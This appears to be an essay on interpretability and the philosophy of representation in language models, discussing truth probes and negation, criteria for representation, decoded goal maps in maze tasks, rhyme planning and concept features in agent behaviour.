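A linear probe scores each sentence as ag + bp, with learned weights a and b. If its training sentences never contain "not", every probe with a + b = 1 scores them perfectly. A probe with a = 1 and b = 0 is also right about all four sentences, while one with a = 0 and b = 1 is wrong about both negated ones. A probe with both weights at one half scores the negated sentences 0, so it performs at chance on them. The same kind of gap in training led some maze agents to rely on the red channel and others on the green.

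Later work suggests that the activations are like this. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found two such directions in several language models, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence is negated. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that probes generalise better when trained on sentences along with their opposites. They also made a model treat false statements as true by changing its activations along a probe's direction, which is evidence that the model uses the information.

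So Levinstein and Herrmann's result showed that those probes had not found truth, without showing that the models lacked a representation of it. The repaired probes could still be tracking a correlate of truth, such as what most people believe, since adding "not" to a sentence also flips whether most people believe it. Telling truth from common belief would require sentences that are true but widely disbelieved.

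### When does a state represent something?

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't represent its age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to argue that a state can carry plenty of information about something without representing it. Representation also requires a system that uses the state in a way that depends on what the state is about.

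*Representation in large language models* sets out three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for when a language model's activations represent something. The activations must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the thing. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for the special case of belief. The internal state should be accurate where we would expect the model to answer correctly, and coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. The early truth probes fail the standards of coherence and consistency across subjects when a sentence contains "not".

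*Representation in large language models* rejects Harding's last criterion on the grounds that misrepresentation alone does not explain a system's failures, any more than representation alone explains its successes. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a related point about brains. Suppose a brain area responds to faces and also to objects that look like faces. As with the toad and the cardboard, we can call the second response a mistake only if we assume something more, for example that faces are what matters to the animal.

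The Golden Gate Bridge feature meets the first criterion if we count only strong activations. It also does fairly well on the second, since raising its activation changed the model's answers in the expected way. A more convincing test would be to switch the feature off and check whether the model gets worse at ordinary questions about the bridge but not at other questions.

The third criterion is harder to judge. When the feature responds weakly to another San Francisco landmark, it could be misrepresenting the landmark as the bridge or correctly representing "something to do with San Francisco sights". The list of texts that activate it can't settle this, so one would have to look at what the model does next. It would make sense to speak of an error if the weak activation led the model to say that the landmark was the Golden Gate Bridge, but "association" would be a better description if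 it only made the model more likely to mention the bridge in passing. The code-error feature is easier to judge, because a program either runs or it doesn't. When the researchers increased that feature's activation on a correct program, the model reported an error that didn't exist.

### A target inside the model

None of these experiments gave the model something to pursue. Arghal and colleagues did, in the experiment with the useless key, and they also looked for the goal square in the model's activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B each grid as text, with one token per square, and trained probes to identify what was in any given square using only the activations and the square's coordinates.

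On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe was correct about 39% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer was correct about 76% of the time, though it may have computed part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. This second probe identified the goal square 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true goal. The activations seem to contain an approximate map of the grid.

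Blurred maps could explain some of the model's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with the best moves on the map they had decoded. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map. In these cases the model may have been heading for the goal but misjudging where it was, which its behaviour alone would not have revealed. Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, so unlike the mouse, it wasn't relying on a particular corner.

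The evidence that the model uses this map is weak. When the researchers copied in activations from a grid with the goal elsewhere, changing a single layer where their probes had read the map did not affect the model's moves. They had to change all the layers, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. Changing every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid to read. By Harding's criteria, the decoded map clearly carries information about the goal, but the model has not been shown to use it. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map became harder to decode (accuracy fell from 75% to 60%) and the next move became easier to decode, so the model may rely on the goal's location at first and then on a plan.

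Lindsey and colleagues have better evidence that a target governs what a model does, although the target is a word. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line as well as the end, so that it led up to "habit" instead. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the new word 70% of the time. Adding the features at other positions had no effect.

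This is close to the detour test, because the model represents a word it hasn't written yet and takes different intermediate steps depending on what that word is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some plans.

A concept should also be usable for more than one purpose. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a small set of internal patterns in Claude that seem to have this property. They located the patterns with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the words the model later produces. The lens averages these effects over many positions in text, some of which add noise (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).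 Each pattern is linked to a word that the model may never write. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model can report which of these words it is "thinking about" and bring one to mind on request, but it is less able to report on the rest of its processing. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model uses these patterns in reasoning. A pattern for "cheese" that served all three purposes would be much closer to Ana's concept than channel 55 is.

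### Knowing, understanding and obeying

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into a feature for deception, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The same distinctions apply to cheese. Suppose someone tells a language-model agent to buy cheese from an online shop, and the first result is a yellow wedge called "Cheddar Deluxe", made from starch and palm oil. If the agent buys it, there are at least three possible reasons.

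| What may have gone wrong | How to check |
|---|---|
| It lacks the concept | Show it the ingredients and ask whether this is cheese |
| It misunderstood the instruction | Ask whether an imitation would do |
| The concept did not govern its choice | See whether it buys the wedge after answering both questions correctly |

Current language models would have no trouble with the first question, so lacking the concept can't be their usual obstacle, as it might be for the mouse. The second reason concerns what the customer meant, and the agent might be right that an imitation would do. Only the third reason resembles the case of the rats that kept pressing for saccharin even though they disliked it.

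A language model's concepts can interfere with its task, as the keys in Arghal and colleagues' grids show. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key every time and used it, so it understood what keys were for. Another set of grids had two equally short routes to the goal, with a key on one of them that had no use. The model picked it up in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key, though with about 100 pairs of runs this is a difference of only about four runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that the instruction did not always override this association. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests also collected useless keys, but it did so because collecting keys had helped it get reward in training, whereas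 the language model had never received any reward from these keys.

A concept can also control a model's behavior when no instruction has made it a goal. The model with the raised Golden Gate Bridge feature talked about the bridge though nobody had asked it to. Conversely, a model can have both a concept and a matching instruction while something else controls part of its behavior.

The key was a distraction, though, that the model could not mistake for the goal. A closer equivalent of the yellow wax would be a grid in which two squares carry the goal's symbol and the instructions explain that the one on the left is a decoy. An experimenter could decode the model's map as it moves through the grid. If the model went to the decoy and its map marked the decoy as the goal, it probably misread the instructions or failed to apply them to the map. It would have followed the symbol despite representing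 the right target if it went to the decoy while its map marked the true goal.
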